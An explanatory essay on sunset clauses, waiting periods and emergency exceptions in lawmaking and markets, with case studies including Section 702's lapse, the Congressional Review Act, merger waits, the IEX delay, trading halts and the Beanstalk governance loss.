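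## Sunset clauses and scheduled reviews

A sunset clause sets a date on which a law or power ends unless someone renews it. This limits how long a hasty decision lasts, whereas readings, second chambers and comment periods delay a decision before it takes effect.

### Reversing the default

A law with a sunset clause expires unless the legislature renews it, while other laws stay in force until repealed. The procedures that slow new laws also slow repeals and renewals, so they help keep permanent laws in force but make temporary ones more likely to expire. In the US Senate, 41 senators can normally block the repeal of a permanent law or the renewal of a temporary one.

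Suppose that, on the earlier scale of strictness from 0 (no rules) to 100 (a ban), one chamber's median is 10, the other's is 60 and the current law is at 50. A permanent law stays at 50, because the second chamber refuses anything laxer. If the law is about to expire and leave no rules at all, the first chamber will accept a replacement only up to 20, which is as far from 10 as 0 is. The second chamber must then accept 20 or less, or have no rules. The law becomes much weaker even though no member has changed their mind, because a sunset clause helps the side that minds expiry least.

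Under a duty to review, a rule stays in force even if the agency never reviews it. For example, the US statute on small entities, which officials blamed for some of the delay in GAO's sample of rules, also requires agencies to re-examine within ten years the rules that weigh heavily on small firms. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) argues that a promise to review, by itself, gives an agency too little incentive to follow through, which is the best argument for attaching an expiry date.

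### From Jefferson to the state commissions

In September 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that every constitution and every law should lapse after 19 years. He had worked out from mortality tables that most of the adults alive when a law passed would be dead by then, and he thought the dead had no right to bind the living. He argued that the power to repeal laws was no substitute for expiry, because factions and private interests get in the way of repeal. Madison objected that property would lose value as each expiry date approached, and that people who leave a law alone can be taken to accept it.

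American states tried a narrower version in the 1970s. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and about three dozen states had followed by the early 1980s. Roughly a third of these later repealed or suspended their laws. The reviews took a great deal of legislators' time and closed few agencies. Texas kept its law. Most state agencies there close unless the legislature renews them, usually every twelve years, after a commission reviews their work.

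Texas also shows how politicians can use a sunset deadline as leverage. In 2017 nobody involved wanted to abolish the state's medical board, but the lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, held back a routine bill to renew it. He did so to force a special session on other matters, including which toilets transgender people could use. The governor called the session, and legislators renewed the board.

In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), the legal scholar Jacob Gersen argued that temporary laws suit newly recognised risks, because legislators can act on what little they know and decide again once they know more. Sofia Ranchordás, who has compared the use of temporary laws in several countries, distinguishes sunset clauses from experimental laws, which try out a rule on part of the population and measure the results. A sunset clause gives legislators an occasion to learn, but if nobody collects evidence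 in the meantime, they will know little more at the second vote than at the first.

### The PATRIOT Act

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act within weeks of the September 2001 attacks, but set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. The expiry date probably made the Act easier to pass, since doubtful members could expect another vote.

When that vote came, after two short extensions, Congress made 14 of the 16 permanent. It set new expiry dates for the other two, which covered wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone and court orders for business records. A third power, covering suspected terrorists with no known link to a group, had the same expiry date. Congress then extended all three several times, once for only three months, without substantial changes.

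The National Security Agency was using one of those powers, the business-records provision, to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. Many legislators who voted for the extensions did not know about the programme, which Edward Snowden's leaks made public in 2013. At the next deadline, in June 2015, the three powers lapsed briefly before Congress restored them and ended the bulk collection. They lapsed again in March 2020, when the two chambers and the president could not agree on a renewal, and Congress has not revived them.

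The early renewals were close to routine. The 2015 deadline produced a real review, but only because legislators had learned from a leak what they were reviewing.

### Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US intelligence agencies make communications companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. Congress enacted it in 2008 with an expiry date, and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The programme also collects Americans' messages with the targets, and the FBI can search these without a warrant. KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) reports that members of both parties pushed for stronger privacy protections at each renewal.

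Supporters of a warrant requirement never won one, but the 2024 renewal did write the FBI's internal approval procedures for searches of Americans' data into law. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), from the privacy news site anoni.net, reports that these searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. The approaching deadline may have helped, since an agency that needs votes has a reason to avoid abuses. WSOC-TV's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* notes that the FBI had improperly searched for information on racial-justice protests and the Capitol riot, which was embarrassing to defend in a renewal year. But the 2025 figure was a third higher than the 2024 figure, a rise that the intelligence agencies described as slight in their report.

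The 2024 renewal lasted two years. Congress spent the spring of 2026 moving the deadline.

| Date in 2026 | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 17 April | move the expiry date from 20 to 30 April | passed |
| 29 April | renew until April 2029 with limited reforms | House 235–191 in favour |
| 30 April | extend for about six weeks | House 261–111 in favour, passed |
| 5 June | take up the House's three-year renewal | Senate 47–52 against |
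| 11 June | another short extension | House 198–218 against |

Longer renewals with fewer changes had already failed in April, when Republicans who wanted more privacy protection sank both a five-year and an 18-month version, as KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) describes. The last vote failed mainly because President Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a housing official with no known national security experience, as acting director of national intelligence. His choice hardened Democrats against even a short extension, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). The deadline did produce a check, but much of it concerned who would run the programme.

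Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but collection under it continued. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits mostly in secret, reviews a certification each year setting out how the agencies will use the power, and it had reportedly approved one in March. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders and directives remain valid until they expire, that companies remain protected from liability, and that the court ruled in 2008 that similar wording had preserved directives under an earlier law. The Brennan Center calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027, 278 days after the power expired.

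Supporters of Section 702 had warned of flying blind if it lapsed. A month after the lapse, Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) found no rush to renew it. Trump was refusing to sign a renewal unless Congress also passed his election bill, the SAVE America Act. In November the new intelligence director, Jay Clayton, told a hearing that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected, according to *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* in the newsletter Banner and Backbone. He still wanted a quick renewal in case companies began refusing to cooperate.

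The pressure should be greater next March. Without Section 702, the government would generally need a separate order for each target and would have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, or about 960 for every day of the year. AI could draft that many applications, but judges would still have to decide them, and many targets would not meet the probable-cause standard. As an alternative, two Senate committee chairmen have asked the administration to prepare, if necessary, an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap.

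Supporters in Congress prefer to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which members rarely dare to reject. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wants it done before the newly elected Congress sits, because "it's going to be a very different 702" afterwards. Negotiators had not decided by 18 November. If they attach it, Congress will renew the power without a separate vote on warrants, and the sunset will have failed to force the debate it was meant to force.

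### Energy rules with an expiry date

Trump's April 2025 executive order, *Zero-Based Regulatory Budgeting to Unleash American Energy*, applied sunset clauses to regulations. It told energy agencies to give each existing rule under certain statutes a "conditional sunset date" one year ahead, after which the rule would lapse unless the agency found an extension warranted. New rules would get at most five years. Jones Day's *Trump Administration's Regulatory Sunset Executive Order Finds Similarities in Longstanding Texas Act* (2025) compares the order with the Texas law. An important difference is that the Texas legislature decides what survives, whereas the order leaves the choice to agencies that the president has told to cut rules.

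The Department of Energy was supposed to comply by 30 September 2025 but published its rule on 29 May 2026, eight months late. The rule covered 28 parts of the department's regulations, 21 of which would have expired after one year, including those on research misconduct and the protection of contractors' employees. The other seven, mostly on security and classified information, would have expired after five years. The department left out its main nuclear safety rules, partly because contractors might not agree to work under rules that could expire, a concern much like the one Madison had raised about property.

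The department said it wanted regular review. It also said that rules should be eliminated "as expeditiously as possible" unless they were required by statute or critical to the public interest. An agency with this view has little reason to spend time extending rules, and letting them expire saves it the work of repealing them.

The department used a direct final rule, a shortcut an earlier administration had tried with gas stoves, saying nobody would seriously object. Fourteen state attorneys general objected in *Comments on Direct Final Rule Entitled "Zero-Based Regulating"* (2026). They counted more than 500 regulations in the 28 parts and called the rule a repeal "with a delayed effective date". They wrote that the department had explained why it left some rules out but had barely explained why it included the others. The department had promised to ask for public comment before letting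 any rule expire, but the rules would lapse on the set date whether or not it did so.

The department withdrew the rule on 9 July, four days before it would have taken effect, according to the National Law Review. An identical proposal, published the same day as the original, is still pending. So the comments delayed the rule and may force the department to give better reasons.

Two other agencies met less resistance. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Implementation of the Executive Order Entitled Zero-Based Budgeting* (2025) took effect on 5 December 2025, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Sunset Rule* on 8 January 2026. Each agency dropped one provision after an objection. Opponents have about a month to notice a direct final rule, and few people outside the field read rules on nuclear licensing.

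### Four reviews a week

An agency with 1,000 rules on a five-year cycle has to review 200 a year, or about four a week. The number of people needed depends on what counts as a review.

| Hours per review | Hours a year | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 40,000 | 19.2 |
| 40 | 8,000 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.5 |

This assumes the expiry dates are spread evenly. If all 1,000 rules get the same one-year date, as the executive order prescribed for existing rules, the agency must review about 19 a week. If it then extends them all for five years, they fall due together again.

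Under that load, staff will be tempted to renew rules or let them lapse in bulk. Idaho has done both. Its administrative rules expire every year, and the legislature used to renew nearly all of them in a single bill. In 2019 the two chambers disagreed and adjourned without passing it. The governor reissued the rules he wanted, and the Department of Energy now cites the resulting removal of more than 19,000 restrictions as a success for sunset review. Many of those restrictions may have deserved to go, but the legislature had not voted to remove them, and the deadline left little time to examine each one.

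AI could shorten a real review by collecting accident reports, compliance costs and old comments, which might cut the work from 200 hours to 40. An agency can also use it to write a renewal without any review. The Energy Department's rule would have required a written finding that an extension was warranted, and a model could produce 200 plausible findings in an afternoon. Because these would look the same as findings from a real review, a better sign of review is how often it leads an agency to amend or drop a rule for a stated reason.

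Even without AI, expiry favours an agency that wants to remove rules, because the agency doesn't have to write anything. Those who want to keep the rules must make a case for each one. Software can help them write it, but they can't make the agency agree. A lapse also leaves less for a court to examine than a repeal, which comes with reasons that judges can test. Lawmakers could close much of this gap by letting a rule lapse only after the agency has taken and answered comments. That would bring back most of the work of an ordinary repeal, which is probably why an agency in a hurry would resist it.

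### Undoing what a temporary law has done

A sunset clause does not slow the first decision, and it may speed it up by reassuring doubters, as it probably did in 2001. It can limit how long a hasty decision lasts, but only if the decision's effects end with the law. A temporary tax meets this condition because people stop paying it when the law expires. But if the minister in the reservoir example floods the valley under a five-year law, the valley will still be under water in the sixth year. Surveillance meets the condition only in part, since expiry can stop new collection but officials will still know what they have read.

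The effect of a sunset also depends on how fast an office works. Suppose Congress gives an office a four-year power to revoke licences, and the office can decide 5,000 cases a year. Congress has in effect allowed 20,000 decisions before its next review. If AI lets the office decide 50,000 a year, it passes that number in under five months and could reach 200,000 before the power expires. Shortening the term to five months would roughly restore the old limit but leave legislators little time for a review. They could instead cap the number of decisions as well as the years, so that a faster office would have to seek renewal sooner.

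## Waiting periods enforced before an act takes effect

A standstill period requires anyone who wants to act to announce the plan and wait a set time before going ahead. Couples in England who give notice at a register office, for example, must wait while the office displays the notice for 28 days, in case somebody knows that one of them is already married. The registrar can't marry them until that time has passed.

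Under a standstill, the person announcing a plan only has to wait, whereas under notice and comment they also have to answer the people who respond. A standstill requires more of everyone else, who must examine the plan in time and have some power to stop it.

### Three months for a national rule

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2015/1535* (2015), a member country that wants its own rules for a product, such as what a bottle's label must show, has to send the draft to the European Commission, the union's executive. The country can't adopt the draft for three months, or longer if there are objections, while the Commission and the other members check whether it would obstruct trade.

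| What happens during the wait | Total wait from notification |
|---|---|
| Nobody formally objects | 3 months |
| The Commission or another country formally objects to a rule on online services | 4 months |
| The Commission or another country formally objects to a rule on goods | 6 months |
| The Commission announces that it is working on an EU law on the same matter | 12 months |
| National governments also adopt a first position on that law | 18 months |

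A government that makes its draft stricter has to notify it again, and the wait restarts, as it does under California's 72-hour rule. A government can claim urgency, but the Commission decides whether the claim is justified.

The European Commission's *The notification procedure in brief* explains that two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice make the waiting period enforceable. In 1996 the court held that national judges can refuse to apply a rule that the government never notified, and in 2000 it extended this to rules adopted during the standstill. In the second case, a buyer in Italy had refused to pay Unilever for olive oil because the labels broke a new Italian law. Italy had adopted that law without waiting, so the buyer could not use it to avoid paying. This enforcement needs no inspector, because anyone harmed by a hasty rule has a reason to check whether the government waited.

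The three-month standstill is often a small part of the total delay. Ireland notified its plan for minimum alcohol prices on 22 January 2016, and the standstill ran until 28 April, according to the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2016). The minimum prices took effect in January 2022. If AI had cut the other years of work and argument to a few weeks, the standstill would have been most of the delay.

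### Sixty days for Congress

The Congressional Review Act gives Congress 60 days to examine a major US rule, starting when the Federal Register publishes the rule or when both chambers have received it, whichever is later. Congress can reject the rule during that time, before companies spend money complying with it.

GAO's *Congressional Review Act* (2026) examined the 462 major rules that agencies issued between January 2021 and January 2025. For 119 of them, about a quarter, the agency set the effective date too early and claimed no exception. Of these, 43 allowed less than 30 days, and in some cases Congress received the rule only after its stated effective date. Agencies claimed an exception, usually good cause, for another 82. They allowed the full waiting period without claiming an exception for only 261 rules, or 56 per cent.

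Many of the breaches probably came from confusion, because in 56 of the 119 the only problem was when Congress received the rule. Both chambers require paper copies. Officials at the Department of Agriculture count a rule as received when it reaches a mailroom in the Capitol, but the Senate counts from the day its official record publishes a notice, which can be weeks later. An agency has to print an effective date in the rule before it knows when the waiting period will start. The EU's waiting period has much clearer dates. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission* (2026), a reply to Slovenia, confirmed that a draft had arrived on 10 June and gave 11 September as the end of the wait.

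An agency that cuts the 60 days short seldom faces consequences. The Act bars courts from reviewing what agencies do under it, and most judges have read this as ruling out lawsuits over the wait. Congress can still reject the rule later. A rejected rule is treated as if it had never taken effect, and the agency can't reissue it in much the same form. But the president can veto the rejection, and presidents rarely want to undo their own agencies' work. Congress has overturned 42 rules since 1996, almost all soon after a new president took office.

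### Thirty days for a merger

Companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify two antitrust agencies, the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, and wait 30 days before completing it. Unless the agencies ask for more information or sue, the wait ends automatically and the deal can go ahead, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a legal guide.

If the agencies ask for more information, the companies normally can't close the deal until 30 days after both have supplied it. Collecting the documents often takes months, during which the agencies can interview customers and study the market. If the companies used AI to collect them in a week, the last 30 days would start much sooner, and the agencies would have to read everything within those 30 days.

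Companies that skip the wait risk a penalty of up to $53,088 a day, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), and a court can order them to comply and can extend the wait. The penalty alone would not deter a large buyer, since two companies that filed their notice but closed a $10 billion deal 30 days early would each owe at most about $1.6 million. Their larger risk is that the agencies persuade a court to break up the merged company.

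In July 2026 the FTC announced a $12 million settlement, its largest for failing to notify a merger. In July 2024 Edwards Lifesciences had bought JC Medical, which was testing a heart valve device, for $115 million plus later payments. At the time, the notification law applied to deals of $119.5 million or more. Edwards also invested $25 million in the seller, Genesis MedTech, and the FTC alleged that the companies had split the deal to avoid the waiting period. Both companies deny wrongdoing.

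The total maximum penalty could have been more than $38 million, according to Davis Polk's *FTC secures record-breaking fines for failure to file HSR*. Edwards paid only about a quarter of its own daily maximum, according to the National Law Review. It also kept JC Medical. One day after that purchase, Edwards tried to buy JenaValve, JC Medical's only competitor, but the FTC sued and a court blocked the deal in January 2026. Edwards therefore got JC Medical quickly and for a modest penalty, but not the monopoly in this kind of device that the FTC feared.

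### A delay of 350 microseconds

These legal waits exist because people need weeks to examine a document. Computers trading on stock exchanges act within millionths of a second, and since 2016 the US exchange IEX has slowed them by sending incoming orders through a coil of optical fibre. The coil, originally 38 miles long, delays orders by 350 microseconds, roughly a thousandth of the time it takes to blink.

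The delay protects orders whose prices follow the market. Suppose an investor on IEX offers to buy a share at the highest price buyers are offering nationally, and that price drops from $10.00 to $9.99 on another exchange. Without the delay, a trader with the fastest connections could see the change first and sell to the investor at $10.00 before IEX lowered the order's price. In an example like this from IEX, the seller's order spends 350 microseconds in the cable. Price updates from other exchanges don't pass through the delay, so IEX has time to lower the investor's price to $9.99.

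The delay stops only this kind of race. It doesn't by itself protect orders at a fixed price or orders that IEX displays to the market, as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) noted in 2020. Some traders can also predict a price change several milliseconds before it happens. IEX (2017) concluded that a delay long enough to stop these traders would be impractical, so it wrote its own program to predict the changes. With the cable, that program can be up to 350 microseconds slower than a rival's and still protect the order.

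Aramian and Comerton-Forde (2023), in *Are Speed Bumps Beneficial?*, point out that IEX's delay is unequal in practice because it holds up traders' orders but not the exchange's own repricing. They also describe an experiment by Khapko and Zoican in which participants spent 20 per cent less on fast technology when a delay let those offering prices cancel without waiting. An equal delay for everyone had no effect, since the fastest participant was still first. An IEX executive similarly argued that the exchange itself should be ["faster than your fastest participant"](S14).

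Studies of IEX's delay are mostly favourable. *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery* (Hu, 2018) compared stocks that had moved to IEX's new exchange with stocks that had not, which was possible because IEX moved them in alphabetical order. Trading costs fell on average, and so did investors' losses to better-informed traders, but the results on how well prices reflected new information were mixed. Zhu (2022) also found that IEX's delay improved the market, but that a similar delay at NYSE American made little difference. Aramian and Comerton-Forde think the evidence for the market as a whole is inconclusive, partly because IEX handles only about 2 per cent of trading.

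Fast traders can also take their business to other exchanges, and Aramian and Comerton-Forde suggest that few exchanges have copied IEX because they fear losing that business. A federal rule limits such moves by generally forbidding exchanges to trade at a worse price than another exchange displays. In 2016 the SEC decided that the rule protects prices on an exchange with a delay of under a millisecond, according to the law firm Parker Poe (2016). Corso (2026) reports in *Exchanges Ask SEC To Delay Trade-Through Rule Withdrawal* that the SEC now plans to eliminate the rule and that some of the largest exchanges have asked it to wait. Without the rule, brokers could more easily ignore a slow exchange.

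### Market-wide trading halts

After the crash of October 1987, US exchanges adopted trading halts that apply to everyone at once. Under the current rules, if the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7 per cent from the previous day's close before 3:25 p.m., all exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes. They stop again if it falls 13 per cent before that time. A fall of 20 per cent closes the market for the rest of the day. Fifteen minutes is far longer than a trading program needs to react, but it gives a fund manager time to find cash, call clients and check whether a rumour is true.

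The 7 per cent halt came into force four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

| Date | Start of the halt | Fall by the end of the day |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 am | 7.6 per cent |
| 12 March | 9:35 am | 9.5 per cent |
| 16 March | 9:30 am | 12.0 per cent |
| 18 March | 12:56 pm | 5.2 per cent |

Prices closed below the halt level on three of the four days but never reached the 13 per cent level. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. Its members ran or used the system they were judging, and nobody can observe what those days would have been like without the halts.

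China's experience with trading halts was much worse. In January 2016 its regulators introduced a 15-minute halt when an index of large companies fell 5 per cent, and closed the market for the day at 7 per cent. The index reached both levels on 4 January, the first trading day, and again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. The regulators suspended the system that evening. After the first halt, traders knew that a further fall of only two percentage points would leave them unable to sell until the next day, so each had a reason to sell immediately. In the United States the gap between the first two levels is six percentage points.

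Economists call the rush to sell before a trading halt the magnet effect. In a 2004 article, Michael Goldstein and Kenneth Kavajecz found that traders in New York sped up their trading before a market-wide halt in October 1997. Hui Chen and colleagues later built a model in which prices become more volatile as they approach the halt level, which makes a halt more likely. March 2020 is a poor test of the effect, because three of that month's halts came within about five minutes of the opening and left traders little time to rush.

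The magnet effect is a risk for any waiting period that starts only when someone crosses a known threshold. Traders sell before prices reach it, and a company can try to price a deal just below it.

### Time locks and the Beanstalk loss

Some blockchain projects use software to enforce a waiting period. Many of these projects run programs that lend or exchange cryptocurrency, and people who hold a project's tokens vote on changes to its programs and on how to spend its funds. A program called a time lock holds an approved change for a fixed period, and no one can make it carry out the change sooner. On Compound, a lending project, the lock lasts at least two days, so users who dislike a change can withdraw their money before it takes effect.

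A time lock also delays repairs. In September 2021 a faulty update caused Compound to start giving away tens of millions of dollars' worth of tokens. Its developers could not simply switch the program off, and the fix had to go through about a week of voting and waiting.

Beanstalk, a project that issued a digital currency meant to be worth one dollar, normally kept proposals open to voters for about seven days. Under an emergency clause, a two-thirds majority could pass a proposal after 24 hours and put it into effect at once. In April 2022, someone submitted a proposal that would hand over the project's funds. A day later, the same person borrowed about a billion dollars in cryptocurrency for a few seconds, enough to control more than two-thirds of the votes, and passed the proposal. Beanstalk lost about $182 million.

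The 24 hours passed as the rules required, but nobody used them to stop the proposal. The two-thirds majority was supposed to show that many people agreed, but one person reached it by borrowing voting power for a few seconds. Finland's emergency route also relies on a large majority, but nobody can borrow votes in parliament this way.

Beanstalk's waiting period came before the vote, with none afterwards, so the funds were gone before anyone could react to the result. A two-day lock after the vote would have given depositors time to leave. A rule counting only tokens that voters already held when the proposal appeared would have made the brief loan useless. When Beanstalk restarted that August, it assigned a group of trusted people to carry out its votes.

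### Who holds the gate

| Wait | Who enforces it | Ways round it | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU standstill | national courts | an urgency claim, which the Commission judges | courts can refuse to apply the rule |
| 60 days for major US rules | mostly the agency itself | the agency's own claim of good cause | usually none |
| 30 days for US mergers | antitrust agencies and courts | a deal below the threshold | up to $53,088 a day, and possibly a break-up |
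| IEX delay | the exchange's cable | other exchanges, or predicting prices earlier | traders can't breach it |
| US trading halts | all the stock exchanges together | selling before the halt | traders can't breach it |
| Time lock | software | an emergency clause | users can't breach it if the code is sound |

The 60-day wait is the weakest of these because the agency that wants to move quickly also sets the date its rule takes effect. An agency that used AI to issue ten times as many rules could break the wait ten times as often without facing any greater consequences. The EU's standstill constrains a government more because other people benefit from enforcing it, but this works only on an actor that needs courts to apply its rule. The merger wait would constrain a fast-moving company only if the agencies could still undo the deal.

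A delay enforced by a cable or a program binds even an actor that doesn't care whether its act is valid, because the act can't take effect any other way. But any act that meets the conditions will go through, however harmful it is. IEX gets around this by using its 350-microsecond delay to reprice orders automatically, so nobody has to notice the threat in time. A standstill on a law or a merger can't work that way, because someone has to read the plan, decide that it is bad and persuade a court or a legislature before the wait ends.

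## Emergency powers, urgent procedures and good-cause exceptions

Most rules that make officials wait have an exception for emergencies. Without one, a regulator who learned that a type of helicopter kept crashing would have to collect comments for a month before restricting its use. But the person who wants to act quickly is often the one who decides what counts as an emergency. The exception is safe only if somebody else can check that decision in time and the ordinary procedure resumes afterwards.

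### Good cause in American rulemaking

A US agency that wants to skip notice and comment must state in the published rule that it has good cause and briefly explain why. It does not need prior approval from a court or legislators. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025), the same claim can also let the agency skip the 30-day wait before a rule takes effect, the 60-day wait for a major rule, and the analysis of a rule's effects on small firms.

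When agencies issue a rule without first proposing it, they usually use an interim final rule, which takes effect at once, and invite comments afterwards. In August 2026 GAO reported that, of 1,177 major rules issued between January 2013 and January 2025, agencies had issued 116 as interim final rules and 12 as direct final rules without a proposal. Agencies cited good cause for 82 of the interim rules, or 71 per cent. For nearly all the others, they cited a different exception or a statute that let them skip comments.

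| Ground for good cause | Interim rules citing it, out of 82 | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Contrary to the public interest | 75 | emergencies and threats to safety |
| Impracticable | 53 | deadlines set by Congress |
| Unnecessary | 13 | technical corrections, or rules whose content Congress has already fixed |

The numbers add up to more than 82 because agencies often cite several grounds. Some of the cases were hardly emergencies. In 2013, for example, the Department of Education changed its student loan rules without a proposal because Congress had altered the loans and the department said it could not finish a comment period before Congress's changes applied. GAO did not judge whether any of the claims were justified.

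GAO's 2012 report found that agencies issued 35 per cent of major rules without a proposal between 2003 and 2010, and cited good cause for 77 per cent of those. The 2026 report's share of 11 per cent is not comparable, because this time GAO counted only interim and direct final rules. Interim final rules alone fell from about 15 per cent of major rules to about 10 per cent, despite the pandemic.

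Covid-19 raised the number of major interim rules that agencies issued from between three and ten a year to 45 in 2020 and 24 in 2021. The number then returned to roughly its earlier level. Agencies published the expected economic effects of only a third of the pandemic rules, compared with 93 per cent of the interim rules issued before the public health emergency.

Agencies often do not return to ordinary procedure after issuing an interim rule. They asked for comments on 115 of the 116 interim rules and received some on 109, but never followed 64 of the 116 (55 per cent) with a final rule. They have little reason to, because the interim rule is already binding. An expiry date would give them one, since an agency that wanted to keep its rule would have to answer the comments before that date.

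As a safeguard, an agency must withdraw a direct final rule if it receives a significant adverse comment, but the agency's own officials decide which comments qualify. For the 12 major direct final rules in GAO's sample, they decided that none qualified.

### When courts accept the claim

Judges examine a claim of good cause only if someone sues. They say the exception should be "narrowly construed and only reluctantly countenanced", and they usually want evidence of a specific harm. According to the Congressional Research Service, a federal appeals court let the aviation regulator skip public comment on helicopter safety rules in Hawaii after seven fatal accidents in nine months. In 2022 the Supreme Court accepted an emergency vaccination rule for health workers, although officials had taken two months to write it. Other courts have rejected claims from agencies that waited six to eight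 months before acting, since an agency can't rely on an emergency that its own delay created.

Judges also accept the exception when announcing a rule in advance would set off the behaviour it is meant to prevent. During the oil crisis of the 1970s, the government froze some prices without notice because sellers would have rushed to raise them first. This is the same problem as the magnet effect in stock markets. In 1992, the D.C. Circuit refused to extend the argument to pipelines because it saw no evidence that developers could use a few months' notice to finish projects they plan years ahead.

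AI could strengthen some of these claims and weaken others. A trader whose software reads a proposed ban within minutes can buy up the product before the ban takes effect, so the agency would have a stronger case for issuing it without notice. But an agency that can draft a rule in an afternoon would have difficulty arguing that a deadline five months away left no time for a 30-day comment period.

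### Repeals without comment since 2025

In April 2025 President Trump directed agencies to repeal regulations they considered unlawful, and to skip public comment under the good-cause exception where they could. The White House review office listed ten recent Supreme Court decisions for them to apply. The rationale was that comment is unnecessary when a rule has to be repealed anyway. The D.C. Circuit had rejected a similar argument in 1982, because the public may have something to say about whether a rule is unlawful. An agency has a stronger case for skipping comment if a court has already struck the rule down.

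Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026) found in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* that few agencies had relied on this theory. According to a count they cite by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, agencies issued about 31 per cent of their final rules without notice and comment between 20 January and 31 July 2025. That is no higher than GAO's figures for 2003 to 2010, although the two counts may define such rules differently. Agencies may have changed which rules they issue this way more than how many.

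The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, used interim final rules to postpone pollution limits. On 31 July 2025 it extended the deadlines for oil and gas producers to control methane leaks. Environmental groups sued, arguing that compliance deadlines are not an emergency. The agency took comments and issued a final rule in December. The court then dismissed the case against the interim rule as moot, so the groups had to start again by challenging the final rule. The producers had their extra time throughout, and no judge decided whether the agency had had good cause.

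In a similar case about steel plants, the same court let the challenge to the interim rule proceed and heard it together with the challenge to the final rule. The court had not ruled by mid-June 2026, when Hart-Curran and Kranz wrote. If courts generally dismiss such cases once a final rule appears, AI would help agencies avoid review, because they could process the comments and publish the final rule before a court could decide the case.

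Agencies that act without taking public comments can also contradict themselves. In July 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency postponed limits on emissions from coke ovens, which make fuel for steelmaking, because it thought plants could not meet the deadlines. In October it changed its mind and withdrew the postponement. In November Trump exempted the same plants for two years under a different law, saying the timetable put them in an impossible position. Hart-Curran and Kranz suggest that a normal comment period might have produced one consistent answer.

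Courts have stopped in time some attempts to skip public comment. They suspended the rule on truckers' licences about six weeks after it appeared. In 2026 a federal judge struck down much of an interim rule on immigration appeals. The government had defended the rule partly as a matter of foreign affairs, but the judge thought this reading would exempt nearly every immigration rule from comment. The government has appealed.

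### Comments that no statute required

Some agencies have stopped inviting comments on rules for which the law never required them, so they did not have to claim urgency. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts rules about grants, loans, benefits and contracts from its comment requirement. The Department of Health and Human Services had voluntarily taken comments on such rules since 1971, but ended that policy in March 2025, saying it imposed costs and made the department less flexible.

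The department no longer needs good cause for these rules, so opponents can't sue by arguing that there was no emergency. In December 2025 the Department of Justice used the same exemption, without taking comments before or after, when it stopped banning recipients of federal money from practices that have discriminatory effects but no discriminatory intent. Hart-Curran and Kranz argue that the change went beyond administering grants and so arguably fell outside the exemption.

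### Laws passed in days

Legislatures have urgent procedures as well. In many of them, the politicians who want the law also decide that it is urgent.

| Law | Introduced | Signed or in force | Days | Who could refuse the haste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's SAFE Act on guns | 14 January 2013 | 15 January 2013 | 1 | the governor |
| USA PATRIOT Act | 23 October 2001 | 26 October 2001 | 3 | a third of the House, or any senator |
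| French health emergency law | 18 March 2020 | 23 March 2020 | 5 | the leaders of both chambers, acting together |
| UK Coronavirus Act | 19 March 2020 | 25 March 2020 | 6 | a majority in either House |
| EU delay to sustainability reporting | 26 February 2025 | 17 April 2025 | 50 | a majority of the European Parliament |

New York's governor can waive the state's three-day wait before a vote on a bill by certifying facts that they believe make an immediate vote necessary. Governor Andrew Cuomo did so for the SAFE Act a month after the shooting at Sandy Hook school. The argument was that three days' notice would start a rush to buy the rifles the bill banned. The state's highest court had ruled in 2005 that judges would not examine whether a governor's stated facts justified the hurry. Within about three months, legislators had to suspend the Act's ban on selling ten-round magazines because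 manufacturers made hardly any of the seven-round magazines it required.

Congress passed the final text of the PATRIOT Act in three days, after debating earlier versions for weeks. The House passed it after 40 minutes of debate, with no amendments, under an expedited procedure that requires a two-thirds vote. The Senate limited debate by unanimous consent. Both requirements are hard to meet, but six weeks after the September 2001 attacks, only 66 representatives and one senator voted against the bill.

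The UK Commons took the Coronavirus Act through all its stages in a single day. The Act expired after two years, and the Commons had to vote every six months on keeping its temporary powers. But the health secretary imposed the first lockdown, on 26 March 2020, with regulations under a separate 1984 public health law that let him act first and seek approval later. MPs debated the regulations on 4 May, 39 days after they took effect and after ministers had already amended them.

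Under France's accelerated procedure, each chamber reads a bill once instead of twice before a joint committee seeks a compromise, and the usual six-week wait before the first debate does not apply. The government decides when to use the procedure, and the leaders of the two chambers can block it only by acting together. Governments now use it for most of their bills. In March 2020 parliament also ignored a 15-day wait that the constitution requires for certain basic laws. The Constitutional Council, which reviews French legislation, excused this because of the "particular circumstances", so even a constitutional waiting period can be set aside in an emergency if the judges share the lawmakers' alarm.

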